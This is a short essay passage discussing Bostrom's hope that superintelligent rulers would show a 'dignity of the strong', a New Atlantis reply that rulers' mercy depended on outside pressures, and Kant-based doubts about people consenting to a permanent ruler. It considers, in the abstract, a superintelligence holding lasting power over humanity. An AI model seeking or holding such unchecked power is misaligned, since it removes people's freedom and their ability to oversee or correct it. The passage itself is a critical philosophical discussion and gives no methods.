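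Relying on the ruler's self-restraint is also risky. Bostrom imagines superintelligent beings that can remake themselves and their surroundings almost at will, and hopes they will have a "dignity of the strong", which consists in holding back. The New Atlantis replies that the mercy of kings and conquerors depended partly on outside pressures, such as religious duty or the thought that their luck might change. Seneca appealed to that last thought when he reminded Roman masters that they could become slaves. This appeal would not work on a ruler that had no reason to expect its luck to change.

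People might agree to such a ruler, perhaps by a large majority and after a fair debate. Their agreement would partly answer the objection that someone had decided their future without asking them. But Bostrom summarises Kant as holding that people who sell themselves into slavery insult their own dignity. People who accepted a permanent ruler would give up their own freedom and also decide for everyone born later, whom nobody could have asked.
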